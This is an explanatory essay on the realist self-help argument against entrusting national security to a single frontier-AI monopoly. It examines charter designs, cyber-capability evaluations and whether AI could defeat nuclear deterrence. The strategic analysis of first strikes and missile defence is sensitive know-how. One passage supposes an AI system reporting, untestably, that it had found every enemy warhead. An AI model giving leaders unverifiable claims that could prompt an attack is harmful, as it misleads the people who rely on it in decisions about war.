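# The Self-Help Argument Against Entrusting National Security to a Frontier AI Monopoly

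## What does the self-help argument claim?

The self-help argument is an objection to every plan to give one holder a monopoly on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems that exist at a given time. Several companies compete to build such systems. Since at least 2023, some researchers have proposed ending that competition by placing all frontier development under a single state, coalition or international body. A charter, or founding agreement, would set out what the holder may do and what it owes to other states. The argument is that a state without frontier AI of its own could do nothing if the holder broke the charter, so no state can entrust its security to the holder. This reasoning comes from realism, a family of theories that explain how states behave by power, the search for security and the absence of a world government.

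*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, gives the main reasons to favour a monopoly. A sole developer could slow down at a dangerous stage, or pause for a few months, without fear that a competitor would overtake it. It could hold back the most harmful uses. It would also find it easier to protect the model weights, the trained numbers that make up a model, from theft. The self-help argument is compatible with all of these points, because a government may agree that racing is dangerous and still refuse to disarm in favour of the one developer left.

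### Who would hold the monopoly?

A coalition led by one state comes closest to today's distribution of power. The leading state builds the systems, and its partners contribute money, talent and parts of the supply chain in return for access. In a joint body with weighted votes, the members own shares and vote in proportion to them. A United Nations project would draw its authority from nearly all states. Forethought considers that version more legitimate and more likely to include China, but less feasible and open to deadlock in the Security Council.

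Forethought's proposal, which it offers as tentative work in progress, is formally for a joint body, but its numbers would make that body a coalition led by the United States. It is modelled on Intelsat, the intergovernmental consortium that began running communications satellites in the 1960s. The nine founding members would be five countries that already share intelligence (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four included because chip production depends on their industries (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Taiwan would stay out of the founding group to make Chinese membership easier, and China could buy in later. The project would hire one or more existing companies to develop AGI, meaning AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than people can, and eventually superintelligence. Members would promise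 not to train any model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps used in training) without the project's approval.

Countries would vote in proportion to their shares. The United States would own 52 percent and the other eight founders 15 percent in total. Another 10 percent would go to countries "in good standing", a status open to any country that stops training frontier models. Later members could buy the remaining 23 percent. Companies could also buy shares, but without votes. Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone, and the other shareholders combined could never outvote it. Major decisions include deployment, the release of weights, limits on the principles that developers train into the AI, and amendments to the treaty. These need two thirds of the votes and the assent of two thirds of the founders, which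 is six of the nine. The founders together would hold 67 percent of the shares, just enough to pass a major decision without anyone else.

Votes matter only while the holder obeys them, so Forethought proposes further safeguards. It worries that the United States might defect, for example by seizing the data centres once AGI exists. Half of the computing capacity would therefore be located in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part, so that unlocking them would require two thirds of the founders.

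### How does a monopoly differ from a ban?

Some proposals would stop frontier development altogether. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would prohibit all new training above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. The coalition would locate the world's AI chips, track new ones and check what their owners use them for. An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its initial members, would govern the agreement. The proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers regard a halt as the only acceptable course because nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligent system share human aims, and a joint global project would not change that.

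A government that wants to cheat on a ban must first build the forbidden system, whereas the holder of a monopoly already has it when it breaks its word. Monitoring under a ban is meant to catch the cheating while other states can still react. A ban does leave some inequality, because the states on the council would direct its enforcement, including the disruption of forbidden projects. But it does not require any state to live beside the kind of superior power the self-help argument describes.

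A ban could also turn into a monopoly. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) examines the conditions on which states might relax or end such an agreement. One option it considers is to allow a single global project while all other developers stay under the old restrictions. It lists as a drawback that a successful project could become powerful compared with any one signatory state. A state that signs a ban therefore has reason to consider what might follow it.

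### Anarchy and self-help

The argument takes its terms from Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979). Waltz used "anarchy" to mean the absence of any authority above states that can enforce agreements between them, not disorder. When an agreement is broken, a state has no equivalent of the courts and police that enforce private contracts. Each state must therefore rely on its own means to survive, a principle Waltz called self-help. He argued that this limits cooperation. A state that receives an attractive offer will ask who gains more from it, because the other side may one day use the larger gain against it. It will also avoid depending on others for what it needs, even where a division of labour would make it richer.

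Mearsheimer (1994), in *The False Promise of International Institutions*, derived a harsher picture from five assumptions:

- The international system is anarchic.
- Every state has some offensive military capability.
- No state can be certain of another's intentions, which may be benign one day and malign the next.
- The most basic motive of states is survival.
- States think strategically about how to survive, though they sometimes miscalculate.

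Together, the assumptions on this list give states reason to fear one another, to depend on themselves and to seek more power than their rivals have, although no single assumption makes states aggressive and the wish to survive is in itself defensive. Mearsheimer accepted that states form alliances, though he called these "temporary marriages of convenience", and that rivals strike bargains. He thought rivals are held back by the concern with relative gains that Waltz had described and by the fear of cheating. Cheating is most dangerous in military affairs, where a rapid shift in the balance of power may let the cheat inflict a decisive defeat. A frontier AI monopoly would make both worries worse, because the holder would by design gain the most and the balance of power would shift before anyone broke the agreement.

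Realists disagree about how much power is enough. Defensive realists such as Waltz think that states mainly want to keep their place in the balance of power and will stop well short of domination when conditions allow. *The Best Defense*, in The National Interest, says those conditions hold when geography, technology or social organisation favours the defender, so that all states can in theory be safe, even under anarchy. Offensive realists such as Mearsheimer reply that no state can be sure it has enough power, so the best position is to be the hegemon, the one state that dominates the rest. In *Mearsheimer's World*, Snyder summarises this theory as one of unlimited power struggle.

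An offensive realist expects the holder of a frontier AI monopoly to exploit its lead, whatever its founders intended, because on this view dominance is the surest route to safety. A defensive realist must first find out whether frontier AI favours attack or defence. If a country with older systems could protect its networks, forces and government well enough, the holder would worry it no more than any other strong power does.

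### The argument in four premises

The argument can now be set out in full:

1. No authority can compel the holder to keep the charter.
2. A state without frontier AI cannot resist the holder.
3. The holder's intentions, or the people who control it, can change.
4. A state must not stake its survival on a promise that it cannot enforce.

Therefore no state can entrust its security to the holder.

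According to premise 1, the holder of the AI monopoly is in a condition of anarchy, meaning that no higher authority can enforce rules against it. Adding a court to the charter would refute this premise only if somebody could enforce the court's rulings against the holder's will.

Premise 2 is the only one that concerns AI in particular, and the argument depends mostly on it. Realists ordinarily assume that all states can hurt one another to some degree, but a strong enough monopoly would make that false. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of advantage that advanced AI might bring. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue its adversaries while nuclear deterrence stayed intact. A "strategic monopoly" would overturn deterrence as well and leave rivals subject to one state's will. Subnuclear dominance would be enough to make premise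 2 true for most countries, but the holder would need a strategic monopoly to make it true for a nuclear power, so the argument is harder to make for France than for Brazil.

Premise 3 can be true even if the holder is sincere at the founding, because the holder may later get a new government, fall under the control of one member or find its promises burdensome. Theorists call it a commitment problem when a promise would benefit both sides, but the party making it will later have reason to break it and nobody can prevent that. Forethought's draft treaty contains an obvious moment for such a change, because it is an interim arrangement, with a definitive one due within five years of the development of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes sooner. The members might then have to renegotiate after AGI exists, when a state that controlled it would need the others far less than it did at the start.

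Premise 4 is a rule of conduct, so a description of world politics cannot establish it alone. It also requires more than ordinary caution. Let *p* be the probability that a state perishes because the holder of the monopoly betrays it, and *q* the probability that it perishes if there is no monopoly, whether through war, an AI accident or conquest by the winner of a race. A cautious government that cares only about survival would accept the monopoly whenever *p* is smaller than *q*. Premise 4 requires it to refuse however large *q* is. A defender of the premise can answer that nobody can estimate *p*, because it depends on governments not yet in office, and that a state that keeps its own means has some influence over *q* but would have none over *p*. This is a fair answer for a state with considerable means, but it helps much less for a country that could not affect the outcome of a race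 anyway.

### What does "cannot" mean?

The conclusion is that no state "can" entrust its security to the monopoly's holder. This may be advice against doing so because it would be imprudent, a prediction that no government will do so, or a moral judgment that a government would wrong its citizens by giving up the means to protect them.

The prediction, the advice and the moral judgment each need different evidence. A single state that joined a monopoly with no safeguard would refute the prediction but not the advice, because that government might have made a mistake. A long record of refusals would show how governments behave, but not that they were wise to refuse. The moral judgment needs a further premise about what a government owes to the people it governs, which realism does not supply. If staying out were more dangerous than joining, a government's duty to its citizens might even require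 it to join.

The conclusion also has a strong and a weak version. Under the strong version, a state should never entrust its security to the holder. The weak version allows this only if the state keeps a hedge, meaning a capability or source of leverage it can use if the promise fails. A hedge could be a kill switch, control over machines that chipmakers need, or AI systems somewhat behind the frontier. A state with a working hedge can resist after all, so premise 2 is false for that state and the strong conclusion no longer follows for it. If no hedge could work against a superintelligent system, the weak version would forbid everything that the strong version forbids. Much therefore depends on whether the switch, the machines or the older models would still be useful when a state needed them.

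### Board members, ordinary members and outsiders

The argument applies more strongly to some states than to others, because under Forethought's design a state's position would depend on its votes and its physical control over the systems.

| Position | Say in decisions | Physical hold on the systems |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52 percent of the votes | Half of the data centres, a kill switch, a part of the encrypted weights |
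| Other founding member | A portion of 15 percent; one of nine founders whose assent counts in major decisions | A kill switch, a part of the weights, possibly data centres |
| Ordinary member | Votes according to the shares it buys; a board seat above 1 percent of the investment | None guaranteed |
| Outsider in good standing | None guaranteed, despite a share of the equity | None |
| Outsider not in good standing | None | None |

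A founding member such as Japan could answer premise 2 by pointing to its switch and its part of the weights. An ordinary member might also have a say through a seat on the board, but it would have no way to stop the machines. It would rely on the founders for its protection, and their interests may not match its own.

Outsiders would depend almost entirely on promises. Those in good standing would get restricted access to the models, trade in AI products, a share of the profits and a commitment that nobody will use the project's AI to violate their sovereignty. The project would decide who is in good standing by its two-thirds rule, and a country that lost that status would also lose the AI trade. A country that refused to sign anything would still face the monopoly, so for outsiders the self-help argument is mainly a reason to oppose the monopoly before it exists. Forethought concedes that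 such a small founding group would be unjust to most of the world's population, but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to keep a single nation from deciding everything.

The argument also applies to the United States, which would have to give eight foreign governments access to a switch over what might be its most important strategic asset. An American realist could object to that for the same reason a Brazilian realist would object to the whole project.

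### Who argues this way about AI?

The four-premise form is a reconstruction, and writers on AI use parts of it for different ends. The closest contemporary statement is Leicht's essay *The Moonshot* (2026), published after American export controls had shut off a leading model in June. He argues that if frontier systems bring a decisive economic and military advantage and the United States is too volatile to rely on, a country either owns a frontier system or is at the mercy of those who do. Leicht counts himself among the critics of the conclusion, but he thinks they dispute only the premises, not the logic. For example, systems slightly behind the frontier may be good enough, Washington may prove reliable, or another technical approach may catch up.

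Leicht argues against depending on one country and its companies without a charter. To cover a chartered holder, the argument also needs premise 4, which people who accept all the facts can still dispute. No middle power, meaning a state with considerable resources that cannot match the United States or China in frontier AI, could pay for a frontier project alone, so Leicht proposes a coalition. He calls for a strong commitment mechanism because America would try to buy members off. But each member would still have to trust promises that no outside authority enforces, which self-help was supposed to make unnecessary.

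Hendrycks and colleagues start from the same realist premise, that states have no central authority above them and rely on their own strength, but they propose a different remedy. If a state nears a strategic monopoly, rivals can sabotage its project instead of matching it, through cyberattacks or, if necessary, strikes on data centres. The expectation of sabotage should then deter states from seeking a monopoly. It is not clear that a chartered monopoly would escape this threat, since a great power outside the charter might see little difference between a coalition's bid for dominance and a single state's. This form of self-help depends on strength, however, and a small state that cannot reach the monopoly holder's data centres gets no protection from it unless a larger state acts.

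### The position in November 2026

No frontier AI monopoly exists, and the talks between Washington and Beijing are not meant to create one. In September the two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides would exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and set up a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents. He mentioned no joint development and expected the competition to continue.

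Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, and Washington had tightened its controls on AI technology only days before (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*).

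Trump's refusal is some evidence for the prediction that states will not accept such a monopoly, though the United States is the country most likely to lead one. In September he had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. That is a front-runner's concern about relative gains, and it is little evidence of what weaker states would do if offered a charter.

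## Would a state without frontier AI be defenseless?

Premise 2 of the self-help argument is that a state without frontier AI cannot resist the holder. In the extreme case, the holder would have a decisive strategic advantage, which *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes "across all levers of power" and to keep that position indefinitely. Patell and Guest add that the holder would have to reduce the harm it expects from retaliation to an acceptable level. A far weaker state can therefore still be safe if it can make the harm to an attacker outweigh the gain.

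If the holder could overpower Brazil but not China, it would have no decisive strategic advantage in the full sense, but premise 2 would still be true for Brazil.

### The case for a decisive advantage

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs this reasoning from its proponents' writings and calls it the dominance doctrine. In this doctrine, AI systems first take over most of the work of AI research, so the developer with the best systems also improves them fastest, and a small lead grows into a large one. The leader then uses its systems to work on weapons, defences and factories, and uses the results to neutralise its opponents' forces with little loss to itself. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom the paper often cites, claims that the advantage would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents.

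Hendrycks and colleagues list weapons that might produce such a result. Their examples for subnuclear dominance are a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure and a new generation of drones. Their examples for a strategic monopoly are sensors that make the oceans "transparent", a way to locate every mobile missile launcher, and a complete missile shield. They also expect superintelligence to speed up all military innovation, so a defender would not be able to focus on preparing for one weapon.

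According to AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. The leading country could then afford the equipment for a strike on a rival's nuclear forces, and countries with weaker AI would struggle to build countermeasures in time. A thought experiment in a paper published by OpenAI assumes that by 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster. Before the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines made its first patrol, the science would be fifty years beyond the level otherwise expected when that submarine retires.

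*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) points out that the leader in AI would not necessarily gain a decisive military advantage if AI spread gradually through many economies, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did. A chartered monopoly would remove much of that obstacle, because the charter would forbid the spread. The holder would not have to win a race either, since everyone else would have conceded it. It remains disputed whether the holder could turn superior AI into superior force, and whether that force could neutralize nuclear retaliation.

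The political scientist James Fearon doubts the nuclear part most of all. His chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection published by the research organisation RAND, begins by objecting that if one side may credit AI with any ability that physics allows, no defence can be adequate and discussion is pointless. He therefore looks for things that even a superintelligent system could not do. For example, it could not foresee which route a general will choose by tossing a coin in private. Nor could it reliably predict the outcome of a long chain of unique events, however much computing power it had, because it would lack the necessary information.

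### Cyber operations

To overpower a state through cyber operations, the holder would have to find flaws in many important systems at once, exploit them before anyone repaired them, and keep the damage going until the government gave in. Laboratory tests mainly measure the ability to find and exploit flaws, which has improved quickly.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks this ability with a "time horizon," the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. AISI sets the reliability at 80 percent and allows each model 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) per task. Under those conditions, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026,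 it estimated that the horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024.

Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did significantly better than the revised trend. Help Net Security reported in *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* that AISI could not tell whether they marked a new, faster trend or an isolated jump. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model improved most on multi-step simulated attacks. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, a newer version of Mythos has since become the first model to complete all of AISI's attack simulations.

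AISI describes its set of shorter tasks as narrow, warns that the fitted curve is not a forecast, and says that its method understates what frontier models can do. A larger limitation is that a test network differs from a country, where government engineers would be restoring systems during the attack and would use AI too. It is still unclear whether AI helps attackers or defenders more in a world with many developers. Under a monopoly, the defenders would have only the models that the holder chose to give them, or older ones of their own. Fearon concedes that if only one side could remove every intruder from its own systems and disable its enemy's command networks, this could greatly strengthen a conventional attack, at least for a while.

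### New weapons, growth and influence

A new weapon gives no power until factories produce it and soldiers or machines can use it. Fearon stresses that turning a brilliant design into a working force takes many small decisions, made by many people with conflicting interests. The holder of frontier AI would have to complete this process faster than its target could respond. Fearon also guesses that better surveillance and targeting would help defenders on the ground, since an attacker must expose itself by crossing territory. In recent wars, drones have helped both attackers and defenders, including Azerbaijan in conquering Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine in holding back Russia.

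*The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that modern war increasingly rewards whoever can destroy expensive equipment with cheap equipment, which might give non-nuclear states some encouragement. A small, specialised model that makes a cheap drone more accurate can have more military effect than a far more powerful general model in civilian use. Such models would probably fall well below any limit a charter placed on frontier training, so a middle power could use them to inflict heavy losses on an invader. But they would not protect its electricity grid from a cyberattack, and a frontier AI holder with automated factories could build far more drones than its target.

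Economic growth is a slower way to overpower other states. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that AI agents will let a country turn capital directly into labour, so that national wealth will depend on how many advanced chips it has. To overpower a state through growth, the holder must keep others from sharing in it and turn it into pressure that the target cannot bear. North Korea is the standard counterexample. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times its economic output, yet they have had little success in forcing it to do anything it strongly opposes. Fearon attributes this to North Korea's nuclear weapons. Before the nuclear age, he writes, such a country would have been basically helpless against a determined great power unless it had a powerful ally. The example is therefore reassuring only for nuclear-armed states, and other states have reason to worry.

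Influence operations would have to change what a population or its leaders want without provoking a reaction that undid the effect. Fearon thinks it fanciful that AI could make large majorities believe whatever its owner wished, and admits that little could be done if it did. He expects it to increase distrust and division instead. But that might be enough for the owner, because a bitterly divided country would struggle to organise any resistance.

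### Could the holder disarm a nuclear power?

Against a nuclear power, all of these routes would have to overcome its second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discussed how an attacker might do this in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. It could destroy the whole arsenal in a "splendid first strike", disable the systems that carry the order to retaliate, or shoot down the surviving missiles. The result would have to be close to perfect. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) notes that even a low probability of one weapon surviving could deter the attempt.

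**Submarines** are the hardest to find. The search area is tens of millions of square miles, and seawater blocks radar and nearly all other electromagnetic signals. Navies have to listen instead, but only low-frequency sound travels far, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI could combine faint clues from sonar, magnetic detectors that sense steel hulls, and satellite radar that picks up wakes. Uncrewed underwater vehicles could carry many of the sensors.

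The attacker would need an enormous number of those vehicles, most of which cannot stay at sea for long, and would have to send some into waters its opponent patrols. The defender could jam their signals or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. One submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attack that missed even one submarine would fail. Winter-Levy cites an analysis by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. Fearon reports a suggestion that the United States, Russia and China could move their submarines to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai if the oceans did become transparent. Britain would be in a worse position because it keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines.

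**Mobile launchers** are more exposed. Russia and China carry some of their missiles on large trucks that move between hiding places. AI is well suited to searching huge collections of images for a known type of vehicle, and anyone can collect pictures of the launchers from military parades. In most published models of such a strike, the attacker bombards the whole area where a launcher might be with nuclear warheads, so it does not have to find the exact spot. AI would shrink that area and so reduce the number of warheads the attacker needs.

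The defender can put netting over roads, build decoys, use tunnels, and move the trucks at night or under cloud. In a crisis it could also destroy satellites to open gaps in coverage, though that would be very provocative. Netting and decoys don't require advanced AI, so a state without it could still use them, but it would have to start before the holder's search became good enough to find the trucks.

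**Command systems** are where AI could plausibly help an attacker most, because the attack could be digital. The American nuclear command network consists of more than 150 separate systems, including satellites, radars, bunkers and aircraft. Some countries have bunkers about 700 metres underground, which could survive a direct nuclear hit. Lawfare points out that nobody can hack the American weapons directly, because they are not networked, but that the systems that transmit launch orders might be vulnerable. An attacker would have to enter those systems undetected, stay there and rely on software it had never tested on the real target. Even then, Fearon argues, the effect would be temporary. The weapons would still exist, so the attacker would have to destroy them or overthrow the government before the network recovered.

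Some states have also arranged to retaliate without a working command system. British submarine commanders carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which they open if they conclude that an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system known as Dead Hand to trigger retaliation if its leadership was gone. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) describes the argument that such automation can reassure a country that fears losing its command network, and the opposing view that it is highly dangerous.

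The holder would have to defeat all these forces at the same moment. Suppose it had a 90 percent chance of success at each of three tasks: finding every submarine, finding every launcher, and silencing the command system for long enough. If the chances were independent, the attack would fail and bring retaliation about 27 percent of the time. Real planners could not even be sure of the 90 percent, since they could never rehearse the attack. The RAND researcher Edward Geist argues that combining all the sensor data may be beyond any computer, though Winter-Levy is not sure he would go that far.

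### How good would a missile defence have to be?

The holder could try to shoot down whatever survived the first strike. A country with 1,000 warheads would still have 100 after a strike that destroyed nine tenths of them. If a defence then stopped 95 percent of the 100, five would arrive. In general, if *N* warheads survive and the defence stops each with probability *d*, the expected number of arrivals is *N*(1 − *d*). The chance that none arrives is *d* raised to the power *N*, assuming that each interception succeeds or fails independently. For 100 surviving warheads:

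| Share of warheads stopped | Expected arrivals | Chance that none arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 95 percent | 5 | 0.6 percent |
| 99 percent | 1 | 37 percent |
| 99.9 percent | 0.1 | 90 percent |

In practice, interceptor failures would be correlated, since a decoy that fools one interceptor may fool many. That would raise the chance of stopping every warhead, but also the chance that dozens get through.

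No existing system comes near these rates against a large attack. A defender has less than 30 minutes to detect the launch, tell warheads from decoys and hit objects that travel at about 20 times the speed of sound. Winter-Levy mentions that an American shield that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles, but not Russia's, could cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years. Decoys are also much cheaper than interceptors. Aschenbrenner answers that robot factories could turn out thousands of interceptors for every missile. That would help with the cost, but the defence would still have to recognise the real warheads. A state that lost faith in its missiles could also deliver nuclear weapons in other ways. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, and Fearon asks why smugglers who bring in large quantities of drugs could not bring in a small bomb.

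Some strategists think a first strike would be valuable even if it only partly succeeded. American policy has long favoured "damage limitation", on the grounds that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. On the traditional view of deterrence, by contrast, destroying 90 percent of Russia's arsenal would be pointless, because the rest would devastate the United States. If the holder's leaders favour damage limitation, they could threaten escalation more convincingly as their defences improved. A nuclear state's deterrent would then weaken gradually, well before anyone could disarm it completely.

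Patell and Guest report that Coates, in a forthcoming manuscript, considers a decisive strategic advantage unlikely even for a sole possessor of powerful AI, because the technical conditions are so demanding. Other researchers cannot check this reasoning until the manuscript appears. However, published work by Fearon and by Winter-Levy and Lalwani also suggests that such an advantage is unlikely, and none of it depends on AI remaining weak.

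### Could a threatened state adapt in time?

Most of these defences work only if somebody builds them before the attack. Winter-Levy therefore compares how fast AI progress turns into military advantage with how fast threatened states adapt. If the advantage comes faster, those states are vulnerable until they adapt. A mild precedent comes from the 1960s to the 1980s, when the United States was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than its own and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The advantage was never large enough for a splendid first strike, and the Soviet Union eventually adapted.

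AI could open such a window without visible warning. Other states would notice if the holder filled the oceans with sensors, but they might not notice that it had become much better at analysing data it already collected. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) says that governments take a very long time to modify strategic weapons, perhaps too long if AI speeds up science. It still concludes that constant innovation could probably preserve an ability to retaliate. But that conclusion is about the United States, which would have advanced AI to innovate with. A nuclear state outside the monopoly would have to keep up using older systems and simple measures.

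A holder that moved more slowly would be less threatening, because each pause in its work would give other states time to disperse their launchers or replace vulnerable equipment. But those states would be relying on the holder to pause its weapons research too.

Adapting also carries risks. Trucks that drive faster have more accidents, and a government that lets junior officers launch missiles runs a greater risk of an unauthorised war. Horowitz (2026) expects nuclear states to be less likely to use AI in ways that speed up escalation if they are confident in their second strike, and more likely if they are not. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. A state without frontier AI might keep its ability to resist only by making an accidental nuclear war more likely.

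Deterrence also depends on what the monopoly holder's leaders believe. If an AI system reported that it had located every enemy warhead, they could not test the claim, and Lalwani doubts that a president would simply accept it. A leader who did accept it might attack and turn out to be wrong. The victim would still be able to strike back, but that ability would have failed to prevent the attack.

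### Why does today's lag say so little about a monopoly?

States without frontier AI are currently not far behind, because open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, follow the frontier closely. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was the best open-weight model AISI tested for cyber skills. It did about as well on narrow tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, and matched Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, in longer simulated attacks. AISI concluded that open-weight models trail the frontier by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025.

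A determined state that lags by this much probably still has a good deal of protection. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that the difference in capability is what matters, and that no threshold separates the first country to reach superintelligence from one that gets there a week later. If China's systems stayed nearly as good as America's, China would probably remain a great power. Supporters of the dominance doctrine disagree only about the period when AI takes over AI research, because a lead of months might then become very large.

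But the lag is short because followers can train their own large models and learn from those the leaders release. A monopoly would forbid this. Forethought's limit on training, for example, would hold the members back while the project itself continued. New open-weight models near the frontier would also stop appearing, and existing ones would grow more outdated each year.

AISI estimated in February that the cyber time horizon doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a lag of four to seven months means that the leader can handle tasks roughly 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. If the holder kept up that pace for two years while everyone else stood still, it could handle tasks about 34 times as long as theirs. Nobody knows whether the pace would last, and a cautious holder might go more slowly. But the gap would grow as long as the holder made any progress, so the success of today's open-weight models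 is poor evidence against premise 2.

### Which states could still resist?

Nine countries now have nuclear weapons (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*). Those with well-protected forces would not be defenseless against conquest, even if the holder's AI were far better than their own. Premise 2 is probably false for Russia, but less clearly false for a country with a small arsenal or only one kind of launcher. A very fast advance in AI could change this, but the holder would need several separate breakthroughs at once and would have to rely on them all untested.

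Nuclear weapons offer less protection against coercion. Winter-Levy describes disputes between nuclear states as contests of nerve, which the side that cares more about the issue tends to win. A nuclear state can credibly threaten to escalate over its territory or the survival of its government, but not over a trade rule or access to an AI model. The holder of the AI monopoly might therefore win most disputes that were not worth a nuclear war. The nuclear state would lose much of its independence, but it would not be staking its *survival* on a promise, which is what premise 4 forbids. To apply the argument to such a state, a realist would have to show that many small concessions could add up to a threat to its survival.

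Countries that rely on a nuclear-armed protector are in a weaker position in a standoff, because the protector would have to risk its own cities for another country's interests. If the protector is also the holder, as it would be for Japan under an American-led monopoly, the guarantee offers no protection against the one state that the charter is supposed to restrain. Premise 2 is then true for the protected country unless it has a hedge of its own.

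For a state with neither nuclear weapons nor a protector, premise 2 is close to true once the holder can do severe damage from a distance. The holder would need only a large and lasting lead in cyber operations or conventional weapons, not a breakthrough against submarines or missiles. Cheap drones could still make an invasion expensive, and Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) argues that middle powers defend themselves better in cyberspace when they cooperate. Technological superiority also doesn't guarantee political control, as the United States discovered in Vietnam and Afghanistan. But those wars ended partly because the United States grew tired of spending money and losing soldiers, and a holder with autonomous weapons and AI surveillance might spend less and lose fewer.

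The self-help argument holds even if the holder of frontier AI can only coerce other states. A government that cannot keep the electricity on or pay its army may fall without an invasion. A holder that could plausibly threaten to cause such failures would rarely have to carry out the threat.

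## Why might a charter fail to bind the holder?

Premise 3 of the self-help argument is that the holder's intentions can change, or that control of the holder can pass to other people. Philosophers raised the same worry about kings. If people give one ruler all the force in a country to be safe from each other, they may not be safe from the ruler.

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes defended giving power to a sovereign who is not bound by any agreement with the subjects. He argued that where no common power enforces agreements, whoever keeps one first has no assurance that the other side will follow, because "covenants, without the sword, are but words". He concluded that people should give up their right to use force to a sovereign who can punish those who break their word. The subjects make this agreement with one another, and the sovereign, who promises nothing, cannot break it. Hobbes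 knew that rulers abuse their power, but he thought civil war was worse.

Supporters of an AI monopoly accept the first half of this reasoning, but apply it to rival developers instead of individuals. They also want a charter that binds the sovereign, though such a charter would be only words by Hobbes's own argument. Nor did Hobbes recommend a sovereign over states. He thought that kings lived in a permanent posture of war towards each other, but that this was less miserable than anarchy among individuals because their subjects could still work and prosper within their borders.

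John Locke replied in his *Two Treatises of Government* (1689) that Hobbes's bargain was foolish. Nobody who takes care to avoid harm from polecats and foxes, he wrote, would think it safe to be devoured by lions. He argued that a person exposed to the arbitrary will of one man who commands 100,000 others is much worse off than one exposed to the arbitrary will of 100,000 separate men. Locke still wanted a government, but one limited by laws, and he thought the people could resist and replace a ruler who betrayed their trust. That remedy requires a people strong enough to resist, and under premise 2 a state without frontier AI is not strong enough. Locke's argument therefore fits the weak version of the conclusion, that a state should not entrust its security to the holder without a hedge.

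### A promise can fail without bad faith

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, showed that an agreement can fail even if neither side is hiding its real aims or will acquire worse ones, which are the usual reasons people distrust a powerful state. In his models of the commitment problem, the two sides understand each other perfectly, their motives never change, and both would like to avoid the costs of war, but the promise still fails if one side would later gain by breaking it.

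His simplest example is a pair of gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can believe the other's promise to leave him alone. Expecting to meet again many times does not help. People who deal with each other repeatedly can usually punish a cheat at the next meeting, but a gunslinger who is shot in the back will not be alive to do so.

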